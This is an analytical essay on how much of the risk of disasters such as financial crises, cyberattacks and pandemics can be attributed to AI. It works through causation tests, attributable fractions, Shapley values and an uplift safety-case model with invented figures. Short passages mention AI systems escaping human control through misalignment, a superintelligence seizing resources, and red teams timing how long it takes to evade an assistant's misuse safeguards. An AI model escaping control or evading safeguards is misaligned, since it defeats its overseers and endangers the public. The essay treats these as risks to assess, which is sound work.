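# Attributing catastrophic risk to AI when it is one of many possible triggers

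## What is the difference between a trigger and a vulnerability?

Attributing catastrophic risk to AI means working out how much of the danger of a disaster comes from AI and how much would exist without it. These disasters include human-caused epidemics, attacks on computer networks, banking panics and long power cuts. Most need both a trigger, which is the event or action that sets the disaster off, and a vulnerability, which is a standing weakness that lets the trigger cause or spread large damage.

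AI is a new trigger for most of these risks, but the underlying weaknesses are often old. Banks ran on borrowed money and hospitals put off software updates long before anyone worried about language models. A criminal, a storm or a clerk's typing error can trigger failures through many of the same weaknesses that an AI system might exploit. Knowing that AI could cause some catastrophe is therefore not enough to know how much removing the AI would reduce the danger.

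### Two crashes compared

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, during the financial crisis of 2007–09, used the terms "trigger" and "vulnerability" to explain why that crisis grew so large. In sworn testimony, printed in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* (2010), he called it essential to distinguish between them. He was puzzled that the supposed cause looked too small for the effect.

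*Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) gives figures for subprime mortgages, the home loans to borrowers with weak credit that most popular accounts blamed for the financial crisis. Data from the time show well under $1 trillion of these loans outstanding in 2007, though some later accounts put the figure somewhat higher. The possible losses ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. World stock markets sometimes lose more than that on paper in a single day, with little further effect.

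Bernanke gave two reasons to doubt that the overall fall in house prices triggered the crisis, even though it wiped out nearly $7 trillion by 2012, far more than the subprime losses. First, much of the fall came after September 2008, when the panic was already at its most intense, so it looks more like a result of the crisis than a cause. Second, Americans had recently been through a paper loss at least as large without major financial instability. When the prices of internet companies collapsed, US households' stock-market wealth dropped from $18.1 trillion in early 2000 to $9.9 trillion in the third quarter of 2002, and a short, mild recession followed.

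So the difference had to lie in what the losses hit. Many kinds of investors shared the dot-com losses, but mortgage losses piled up in a few places, notably banks, securities dealers and the vehicles that held bundles of loans. These were highly leveraged, meaning they had bought most of their assets with borrowed money. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three members of the inquiry commission, noted in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that some of the failed firms held $35 of assets for every $1 of their own capital. At that ratio, a 3 percent fall in the value of the assets costs $1.05 for every $1 of capital, which wipes out the firm's capital, while an investor who had borrowed nothing would lose only 3 percent.

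Short-term funding then turned losses into a panic. Many of these firms financed long-lived assets with loans that they had to keep renewing, often in the "repo" market, where a borrower hands over securities as collateral and receives somewhat less than their value in cash. As lenders began to doubt the collateral, they lent less against it or stopped lending. Borrowers then had to sell assets, which pushed prices down, weakened other firms with similar assets, and frightened lenders further. Deposit insurance had largely ended such runs among ordinary savers, but these lenders had no such protection.

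Comparing the two episodes shows that the size of the first loss explains very little on its own. The comparison cannot show how much of the damage came from leverage and how much from short-term funding, because the episodes differed in the kind of asset, the borrowing behind it, and who held it.

Bernanke (2013) argued in *Monitoring the Financial System* that regulators should concentrate on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, because shocks are bound to come. Without vulnerabilities, a trigger may cause large losses for particular firms or investors, but it will generally not produce a full crisis. The Federal Reserve still organises its monitoring this way, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls shocks "inherently difficult to predict". The advice depends on triggers being numerous and hard to foresee. If a vulnerability has only one plausible trigger, and someone can reliably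 block it, blocking the trigger works as well as fixing the vulnerability.

People who study industrial accidents make a similar distinction. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide...* describes James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which separates active failures (errors or violations by front-line workers) from latent ones, such as poor management decisions and flawed design. In this model, an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up.

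### The other terms, and a kitchen fire

A fire in a block of flats illustrates the remaining terms. Someone leaves a pan of oil on the stove, and residents have wedged open the fire doors on the stairs for years.

| Term | Meaning | In the block of flats |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or action that sets a catastrophe off | The oil catches fire |
| Vulnerability | A standing weakness that lets a trigger cause or spread large damage | The open fire doors |
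| Amplifier | Something that enlarges the damage after the trigger, without starting it | A neighbour throws water on the burning oil |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened had one factor been absent and the rest been as they would then have been | The same evening with the doors shut |
| Baseline | The situation against which one measures an added risk | The block before a tenant bought a deep fryer |
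| Marginal risk | The difference in risk between a situation with the new thing (here, a given AI system) and the baseline | The extra chance of a serious fire once the fryer is there |
| Total risk | The whole probability of the harm, from all causes together | The chance of a serious fire from fryers, pans, cigarettes and wiring combined |

Bernanke speaks of vulnerabilities that "amplify" a shock, which is reasonable in ordinary English. A separate word is still useful for factors that join in only after the trigger. In a house fire, for example, open doors are a vulnerability because they were open before the fire started, while a neighbour who arrives with a bucket is a later factor.

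A counterfactual describes the world without one factor, including what people would have done instead. That last part is easy to overlook. Without the fryer, the tenant may go back to frying in an open pan, which could be worse.

Suppose that the block has a 4 percent chance of a fire each year without the fryer and a 5 percent chance with it, and that one fire in four reaches the stairs while the doors stand open. The fryer raises the total risk of a serious fire from 1 percent a year to 1.25 percent, so its marginal risk is 0.25 percentage points. If the residents shut the doors and only one fire in fifty reaches the stairs, the total risk with the fryer falls to 0.1 percent and the fryer's marginal risk falls to 0.02 percentage points, even though the fryer hasn't changed. An AI system's marginal risk likewise depends partly on the state of everything around it.

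### Four roles for AI

AI can be a trigger. It can also amplify trouble that something else started, as when automated trading programs all sell on the same bad news. It can create a new vulnerability. It can also help with repairs, for instance by finding flaws in old software so the owner can fix them.

Published warnings often fail to distinguish triggers from vulnerabilities. In spring 2026 the New York Fed asked 20 market contacts which shocks would most harm the US financial system. According to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026), several said that worries about AI companies' valuations could set off a market correction, as could an escalation of the conflict with Iran, which makes AI one possible trigger among others. By November, 87 percent of respondents to a Fed survey regarded AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent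 in spring, as International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reported. That figure does not distinguish respondents who think AI shares are overpriced from those who fear AI-assisted hacking. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns about heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers. That dependence is a vulnerability, and the trigger could be an ordinary technical fault.

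Another edition of the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* warns that new technologies like AI might make new kinds of cyber event possible, but that software malfunctions have already disrupted financial services. It adds that existing financial weaknesses can make the shock from either trigger worse.

One system can play several roles at once. Suppose most large banks rent the same AI model from one company, and the model is good at finding software flaws. A thief uses it to break into a payment system, so it helps to supply a trigger. The banks' own engineers use it to repair similar flaws elsewhere. If the banks also come to depend on it for daily operations, they share a new vulnerability, because an outage at the company would stop all of them at once. Whether the model raises or lowers total risk depends on the combined effect of all these uses, which can't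 be determined from a list of its dangerous capabilities alone.

### When AI weakens and something else strikes

So far AI has mostly appeared as a new trigger acting on an existing weakness in society, but AI can also create the weakness. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes by which AI might end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. On the decisive route, the catastrophe is abrupt. The standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and takes over the resources people need to live. On the accumulative route, many smaller AI-caused disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

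Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, hackers exploit household devices, surveillance has weakened trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Society could have survived any one of these problems by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, a distrustful public resists efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

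In this story AI is also the trigger, but the definition does not require that. Kasirzadeh writes that the weakened system is most exposed when external events put it under further stress. A solar storm or an ordinary war would qualify. An investigator who looked only at the final event would then blame the storm and miss AI's role, though the usual worry is about overstating that role.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. That is a reason to expect damage to spread, but the world recovered from COVID-19, so the pandemic is weak evidence for irreversible collapse. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies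 that the complexity is realistic and requires better monitoring, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The 2040 story is a thought experiment in which AI contributes to nearly every weakness, so it cannot show how far the same weaknesses would have grown without AI.

The distinction still has practical consequences. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for the decisive route, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies for the accumulative route that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, adopts the same division and lists mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge among the accumulative risks.

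Even the loss of human control over an AI system involves both a vulnerability and a trigger, although it sounds like a trigger alone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to escape control. Escape still requires a catalyst, either misalignment (the system pursues aims its makers did not intend) or a malfunction, and safeguards may contain the system even then.

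### Which weaknesses were causes?

Bernanke's way of thinking has a cost. Once people start looking for vulnerabilities they find them everywhere, and a long enough list will seem to explain any disaster. Keith Hennessey and the two colleagues who joined his dissent, three of the inquiry's ten commissioners, made this complaint about the majority's report of almost 550 pages. "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis," they wrote. (Their own list of essential causes has ten entries, which is hardly short.)

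The dissenters proposed a stricter standard, under which a factor is an essential cause only if removing it would have changed the outcome. They applied it to mortgage fraud, which had increased substantially during the housing boom and had done tremendous harm. But lending standards were so lax that lenders could legally make huge volumes of bad loans, and the dissenters judged that the bubble and the crisis would probably have happened without any fraud. They therefore classed fraud as a contributing factor and an early sign of deeper trouble rather than an essential cause.

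Nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis, so Hennessey and colleagues looked for places where a supposed cause was missing. Spain, Australia and the United Kingdom had housing bubbles with mortgage systems very different from America's. Banks failed in European countries with stricter regulation. These cases count against any explanation that depends on something unique to the United States.

The dissenters also disputed part of Bernanke's account. He emphasized "shadow banks", firms that do the work of banks outside normal bank regulation. The dissenters thought the term dangerously imprecise and pointed out that Wachovia, a large insured bank under Fed supervision, also suffered a run. If closely supervised firms failed alongside lightly supervised ones, extending the existing supervision to all firms would probably not have been enough. The dissenters did agree with Bernanke about leverage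 and concentrated losses. They wrote that these two features explained why the crisis did more damage than larger losses of wealth had done in the past.

The removal test applies to triggers too. Popular accounts often blame the panic on the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Ten large firms failed, nearly failed or had to restructure that month, and the dissenters called it a mistake to attribute the whole panic to one of them.

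The result of the test depends on what counts as the outcome. Without subprime losses there might have been no crisis in 2007, but another shock could have hit the same overborrowed banks a few years later. With less borrowing, the subprime losses would still have happened, but they would have done less damage. Removing the trigger changes when, and perhaps whether, the disaster happens, while removing the vulnerability mostly changes its size. Both factors can also pass the test, as in the block of flats, where people would have been safe if either the stove had been off or the doors had been shut.

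## How is AI's share of a risk calculated when several causes act together?

Hennessey and colleagues asked whether the financial crisis would have happened without mortgage fraud. This is the but-for test, the standard legal test of causation. It works well when a harm has one plausible cause. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes four kinds of problems with the test when there are several.

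Asking what would have happened without a given cause raises two problems, even when only one cause is suspected. Suppose someone wrongly destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman then falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can prove that a shipmate would have thought of the life preserver in time and thrown it far enough. It is also unclear what to imagine in place of the act, since heavy seas might have wrecked the life preserver anyway. Both problems arise when asking what would have happened without an AI system. The attacker might have given up, or he might have hired someone with the necessary skills.

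The third problem is that the test counts too many things as causes. Suppose a railway wrongly delays a train, and much later a flood damages the train further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, yet few people would say that the delay caused it.

The fourth problem matters most here, because the but-for test can also imply that nothing caused the harm. Suppose two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so by the but-for test neither caused the loss. This is overdetermination, in which each of two or more causes was enough for the outcome. In the version called pre-emption, the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. By the test, neither fire caused the loss in this case either, although almost everyone would say that only the first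 did.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to handle pre-emption by tracing the chain of events from cause to effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on her decision to fire, because he would have shot the dictator if she hadn't. But the bullet in the air depends on her decision, and the death depends on that bullet, because by then he has already held back. Lewis counted a chain of such dependences as causation, so on his account her decision caused the death.

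The method fails if the second attacker never calls off the attack. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it while Billy's is still in the air, the breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point along its path, because Billy's would have broken it anyway. The same problem could arise if an intruder using AI shuts down a hospital network minutes before a gang without AI would have done so through the same unpatched flaw.

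Courts and legal scholars have modified the test in several ways. One is to ask whether the act made the harm happen earlier. Another is to describe the harm in great detail and ask whether it would have happened in exactly that way without the act. Lewis disliked this second approach because it produces too many causes. For example, if a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of death. A third modification is the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the harm and would not have been enough without that event. Each of the merged fires passes, but the late fire fails because the house had already burned down when it arrived, so its set of conditions was not sufficient.

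These modifications to the but-for test are meant for deciding who caused a harm, but the plain test often gives the right answer when someone is deciding what to prevent. If two fires are approaching a house and either would destroy it, putting out only one will not save the house, even if the person who lit that fire is to blame.

Most AI risks involve chance, so a factor may make the harm more likely without determining whether it happens. To cover such cases, Lewis imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely the bomb is to go off. Someone who turns the dial up and gets an explosion has caused it, even though the bomb might have gone off at the lower setting. If a factor can cause harm by raising its probability, it makes sense to ask how much the factor raised it.

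### Component causes

Epidemiologists have a model of causation that closely resembles the NESS test. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduce it with the example of a light switch. The wiring, the bulb and the power supply matter as much as the switch, but people take the switch for the sole cause because it is the last part to act and usually the only one they touch. People can easily make the same mistake about a new AI system because it is the most recent change.

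In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. "Minimal" means that every member is needed for the set to be sufficient. The members are called component causes. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component cause can belong to more than one.

The components need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently damages their balance. Many years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury and the ice belong to the same sufficient cause, along with the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail. In catastrophe terms, the poor balance is a vulnerability and the slip is the trigger.

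Blocking any one component prevents every case that needs it, so prevention can begin before anyone has identified the whole set. The strength of a cause also depends on how often the other components it needs are present, which is why shutting the fire doors in the block of flats made the deep fryer less dangerous.

*Unraveling Causality* points out that this model and the but-for approach address different questions. Component causes help explain why something happens, while counterfactuals address what would happen if conditions were different. Estimating AI's share of a risk requires counterfactuals, though component causes help explain the results.

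### How 80 percent and 90 percent can both be right

The attributable fraction is the share of a risk that would disappear if one factor were absent:

attributable fraction = (risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor

This example uses invented annual probabilities of a catastrophe, which depend on whether AI is available to attackers and whether a particular weakness has been repaired.

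| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness repaired | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Weakness open | 0.4% | 2.0% |

With both factors present, the risk is 2.0 percent (bottom right corner). Removing AI lowers it to 0.4 percent, so AI's attributable fraction is 1.6 ÷ 2.0, or 80 percent. Repairing the weakness instead lowers it to 0.2 percent, so the weakness's attributable fraction is 90 percent. The two fractions add up to 170 percent.

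Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Assume for simplicity that neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe. The 2.0 points of risk then split into four parts:

- 0.1 points are there whatever anyone does about AI or the weakness.
- 0.1 points need AI but not the weakness.
- 0.3 points need the weakness but not AI.
- 1.5 points need both.

Removing AI eliminates the second and fourth parts of the risk, and repairing the weakness eliminates the third and fourth. The fourth part, the 1.5 points that need both factors, is 75 percent of the total risk and appears in both calculations. Removing both factors would eliminate 95 percent of the risk, but adding their separate shares gives 170 percent because the fourth part is counted twice.

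Rothman and Greenland make the same point with invented cancer rates. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 in 100,000 develop head and neck cancer each year. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of their cases and alcohol for 67 percent. They conclude that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit". The household light needs a bulb, wire, a switch, a grid and a power source. *The causal pie model* counts each as 100 percent responsible for the light, which makes 500 percent in total.

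It is a mistake to assume that the shares of different causes must add up to 100 percent. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancer, leaving much less than 40 percent for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because one case of cancer can need both asbestos and cigarettes. The 40 percent figure may still have been too high, but subtracting the shares of other causes could not show that. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a related inference in breast cancer research, where reports that the major risk factors account for about 25 percent of cases have led people to conclude that the other 75 percent is not understood. In the invented example, the same subtraction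 would leave only 10 percent of the risk for AI because the open weakness explains 90 percent, although AI's actual fraction is 80 percent.

Sometimes, however, the fractions add up to too much because they were calculated wrongly. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20 percent of the population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, another 30 percent has one that triples it, and nobody has both. Calculated separately, the fractions are 16.7 and 37.5 percent, or about 54 percent together, but removing both exposures would eliminate only about 44 percent of cases. The sum is too high because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total number of cases, not because any cases are counted twice. With those extra cases included, the fractions are 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to the correct figure.

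The formula also needs a sound estimate of what the risk would have been without the factor. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) warns that comparing people who have a risk factor with people who don't could make Swiss cheese look responsible for cot deaths. Companies that adopt AI early probably differ from other companies in many ways, so the difference in their losses doesn't measure AI's effect. The paper adds that "removing" a factor in these calculations means imagining a world where it was always absent. That is a bigger change than withdrawing it today, because users of a withdrawn AI model still have any instructions and software flaws they already found with it.

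Like marginal risk, an attributable fraction changes with the situation, but it can stay high even when removing the cause would barely reduce the risk. After the weakness is repaired, AI still accounts for half of the remaining risk, but removing AI would lower the annual risk by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points before the repair.

### Dividing the excess with Shapley values

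Some purposes require shares that add up to 100 percent. An insurer billing two parties for a joint loss, for example, could not charge them a combined 170 percent of it. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the total.

The calculation removes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. The two factors in the example raise the risk from 0.1 to 2.0 percent, so there are 1.9 percentage points to divide between them.

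| Order of removal | Reduction from removing AI | Reduction from repairing the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Weakness first | 0.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.85 points | 1.05 points |

The averages add up to 1.9. Each factor gets the part of the risk that needs only that factor, plus half of the 1.5 points that need both. The equal split is a fairness rule built into the method. Nothing about the catastrophes requires it, and Rothman and Greenland would object to reading it as a physical fact. They describe a breed of fowl whose shanks turn yellow when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will call the trait genetic, while a farmer who has only that breed and feeds it two kinds of corn will attribute the trait to the feed. They see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

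Outside epidemiology, Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that these values give better answers than simple counterfactual differences when several people contribute to a result. Suppose three gangs are about to attack a power company and any one of them would succeed, so the disaster is overdetermined. Removing one gang makes no difference, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although their joint impact is the whole disaster. The Shapley value assigns each gang a third of that impact.

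A third is the wrong number for choosing a repair, though, because arresting one gang would achieve nothing. In the earlier example, AI's share of 0.85 points is too low if AI is removed before the repair, which would cut the risk by 1.6 points, and too high if AI is removed afterwards, which would cut it by 0.1.

*Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* models 11 barriers to getting an algorithm's decision corrected, including ignorance of the law and corrections that never reach other databases. If the chances of getting past each barrier are independent, a person has a 0.0018 percent chance of getting past them all. The barriers' Shapley shares are fairly even, with the largest at 11.0 percent, but removing any single barrier achieves almost nothing because the others remain. The paper therefore treats its shares as an allocation, "not as a causal claim".

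Ferguson and colleagues ran into two practical difficulties when they applied the averaging method to ten risk factors for stroke, using a study that covered 32 countries. The first is that the number of orders in which factors can be removed grows very quickly. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million orders, so they recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000. The second is that risk factors affect one another. A better diet lowers blood pressure, for example, which changes how much blood-pressure treatment can still achieve. To account for this, they used a map of the causal links to simulate each removal and its knock-on effects, which works only if the map includes the important common causes.

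AI and old weaknesses may well be linked in this way. Engineers use AI to find and repair flaws, so a world without AI might have fewer attacks but more unrepaired flaws. The example above assumes that removing AI would leave the weakness unchanged. If more flaws would in fact go unrepaired, the example overstates the benefit of removing AI.

### When another trigger is on its way

In the two-fires case, the replacement trigger is already visible. Over decades, a trigger that nobody can see yet could also be the replacement, as long as it arrives before someone repairs the weakness.

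Suppose AI produces triggers at an average rate of 0.02 a year, while storms, accidents and attackers who don't use AI produce them at 0.08 a year. Each trigger has a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. Catastrophes then arrive at a rate of (0.02 + 0.08) × 0.1 = 0.010 a year. Without AI the rate would be 0.008, so AI accounts for a fifth of the total rate.

If nobody ever repairs the weakness, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1 ÷ 0.010, or 100 years. Removing AI extends the average wait to 125 years but does not prevent the catastrophe. In four out of five possible histories, some other trigger causes the first catastrophe, so removing AI does not change its date. In the fifth, AI is the first trigger, and removing it delays the catastrophe by another 125 years on average. Averaged over all five histories, the delay is 25 years.

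Now let repairs arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year, so that the average wait for one is 20 years. The catastrophe and the repair are in a race, and with constant rates the chance that the catastrophe wins is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

- With AI, 0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.05) = 16.7 percent.
- Without AI, 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.05) = 13.8 percent.

Removing AI now permanently prevents some catastrophes, because the weakness can be fixed in the time gained. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.9 percentage points. Whether that reduction justifies the measure also depends on what must be given up to achieve it. A policy that only delays triggers is much more valuable when someone is using the delay to fix the weakness.

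These figures assume that the other triggers stay the same. If half of the people who would have used AI found another way, removing AI would lower the catastrophe rate only to 0.009 a year, and the average wait would be 111 years rather than 125. The example also assumes that repairs don't depend on triggers, but a failed attack sometimes prompts an organisation to make repairs. Nine in ten triggers in this example fall short of catastrophe, so removing the ones that involve AI could slow repairs a little.

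### Harms that would have happened anyway

In the race against repair, AI supplies a fifth of the triggers, so it sets off a fifth of the catastrophes. But removing AI cuts the chance of a catastrophe by only about 17 percent, from 16.7 to 13.8 percent, because in some cases another trigger would have set off the catastrophe later, before the repair.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguished excess cases of disease from etiologic cases. An excess case would not have happened by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is any case the exposure helped cause, even if it only made the case happen sooner. Every excess case is therefore etiologic, but not every etiologic case is an excess case.

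In one thought experiment, a nuclear weapons test exposes a group of soldiers to radiation. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, while a perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have done so without the exposure. The excess is six cases, or 25 percent of the total. The radiation may have given leukaemia to six men and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought the disease forward by five years in every man who was going to get it. In that case, the six who fell ill in the last five years of the study would otherwise still have been healthy when it ended. The excess is again six, but the radiation harmed all 24.

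The case counts are the same either way, so a larger study would not settle the matter; only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could. If a court compensated only claimants whose probability of causation exceeded 50 percent, and used the excess fraction as that probability, it would reject every claim, even if the radiation had injured every claimant.

A longer follow-up can widen the gap. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, but they would all have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero. In the example of the never-repaired weakness, the excess fraction also shrinks over time, even though AI sets off a fifth of the first catastrophes throughout. Over 20 years, removing AI cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 18.1 to 14.8 percent, a relative reduction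 of about 18 percent. Over 500 years, it cuts the chance from 99.3 to 98.2 percent, a relative reduction of about 1 percent.

An estimate of AI's excess risk can therefore understate how often AI played a causal part, and the gap grows over longer periods. The etiologic share, however, ignores how much time the exposure took away. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death, just as it would have if the shell had missed and he could have lived another 70 years. For cases where timing matters, they suggest measuring the time lost directly, for example as years of life. For the never-repaired weakness, the time lost is 25 years, which is easier to interpret than either percentage. If the catastrophe would end civilisation, losing those 25 years matters a good deal, even if it would have happened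 later anyway.

### Necessary and sufficient, as probabilities

A risk analyst looking ahead asks how much AI adds. Someone looking back at a catastrophe wants to know how likely it is that AI made the difference in that case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that keep such questions apart. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state them for any cause and effect, and for AI and a catastrophe they become:

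- The probability of necessity is the chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, given that AI was present and the catastrophe did happen.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that AI would have produced a catastrophe, given that AI was absent and no catastrophe happened.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance, before anyone knows the outcome, that a catastrophe would happen with AI and would not happen without it.

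Statistics alone usually can't determine these numbers exactly, because nobody observes the same year both with and without AI, but they can set limits. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the limits that Tian and Pearl derived, which the first invented example can illustrate. With the weakness open, the annual risk is 2.0 percent with AI and 0.4 percent without it. The difference is assumed to be causal, with no hidden factor that influences both the presence of AI and the risk.

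The probability that AI is both necessary and sufficient must then be at least 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 percent and at most 2.0 percent, the total risk with AI present. Dividing these bounds by 2.0 percent gives a probability of necessity between 80 and 100 percent. The probability of sufficiency is between about 1.6 and 2.0 percent. So if a catastrophe happened, AI was very probably necessary for it, but adding AI to a year that would otherwise have no catastrophe would very rarely cause one.

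The lower limit of 80 percent is the attributable fraction again. It equals the probability of necessity if AI never prevents a catastrophe. But suppose that AI tools would have stopped every one of the catastrophes that make up the 0.4 percent. Then no catastrophe in the world with AI would have happened without it, and the probability of necessity is 100 percent. AI's defensive uses can thus make AI more likely to be a necessary cause of the catastrophes that remain, while the net risk it adds stays at 1.6 points.

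The open weakness has very similar values, with a probability of necessity between 90 and 100 percent and a probability of sufficiency of about 2 percent. Pearl's measures don't show which factor is the trigger and which is the vulnerability, because that takes knowledge of the mechanism. They are also subject to the problem of pre-emption. In the trench, the soldier would have died that day with or without the bullet, so the probability that the bullet was necessary for death by nightfall is zero.

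More knowledge of the mechanism can narrow the limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete maps of what affects what to rule out some of the possibilities that the raw data allow. There are hardly any data on catastrophes that have never happened, so the risks of 2.0 and 0.4 percent would be judgements. The uncertainty in those inputs would probably matter much more than the gap between 80 and 100 percent.

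### Risk factors for existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord has applied the same reasoning to existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he pointed out that people usually divide this risk by its direct causes, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. One can also pick any feature of the world and ask how much lower the total risk would be without it. Ord calls a feature that raises the total an existential risk factor, and one that lowers it, as better education might, a security factor.

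Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and guessed that eliminating the chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of it. That is one in 60, or between one and two percentage points. Much of this reduction would come from better international cooperation and from building fewer weapons. Ord put the direct risk from climate change at about one in 1,000 and its contribution as a risk factor at between 0.1 and 1 percent, largely because it strains the institutions that have to deal with other problems. Ord called the climate figures very rough guesses, and the war figure has no firmer basis.

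Each of these numbers is an attributable risk, the percentage points by which total risk would fall if that factor were removed first. Ord noted that they "don't have to add to one", because factors overlap and removing one changes how much removing the next would reduce the risk. AI can therefore appear twice in Ord's accounts, as a direct threat and as a factor that worsens other threats. Adding the two figures without checking for overlap could count some of the risk twice.

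Ord also worried that the concept could draw effort away from neglected dangers towards popular causes where one more person makes little difference, because almost anything people already care about affects existential risk in some way. A large attributable share is not evidence that anyone can do much about the factor.

Ord also cautions about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters have to coincide. If each has a one in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000, so such scenarios tend to be very unlikely. This caution applies much less when one of the two conditions is a standing vulnerability. Unpatched software and overborrowed banks are present every year, so if a trigger has a one in 100 chance and needs such a weakness, the chance of both being present is still close to one in 100.

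## What should AI's added risk be compared with?

The calculations so far compared a world with AI to a world without it. A company deciding whether to release its next model faces a narrower choice, because other AI systems will stay in use whatever it decides. The risk the release seems to add therefore depends on the baseline.

### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out one way to calculate marginal risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The attackers in this one are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer of an AI assistant takes three steps:

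1. Estimate the existing risk, with no assistant deployed.
2. Estimate the risk with the assistant deployed, first without its safeguards and then with them.
3. Subtract the existing risk from the risk with the safeguarded assistant.

Each estimate of risk uses the same formula:

expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts. Only p(t) differs between the situations.

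The model represents safeguards as time an attacker loses. The developer pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get harmful requests answered. An attacker who loses half of the available time to safeguards makes only as much progress as they would in half the time with an unprotected assistant.

To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose that 100 novices a year each work for 20 weeks, spend 10 of those weeks evading the safeguards, and kill 1,000 people if they succeed.

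| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.05% | 50 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 1,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 200 |

The safeguarded assistant's marginal risk is 200 − 50, or 150 deaths a year. Clymer and colleagues call this difference "uplift". The word more often means the improvement in one person's ability to do the task, which here is a rise in the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.2 percent.

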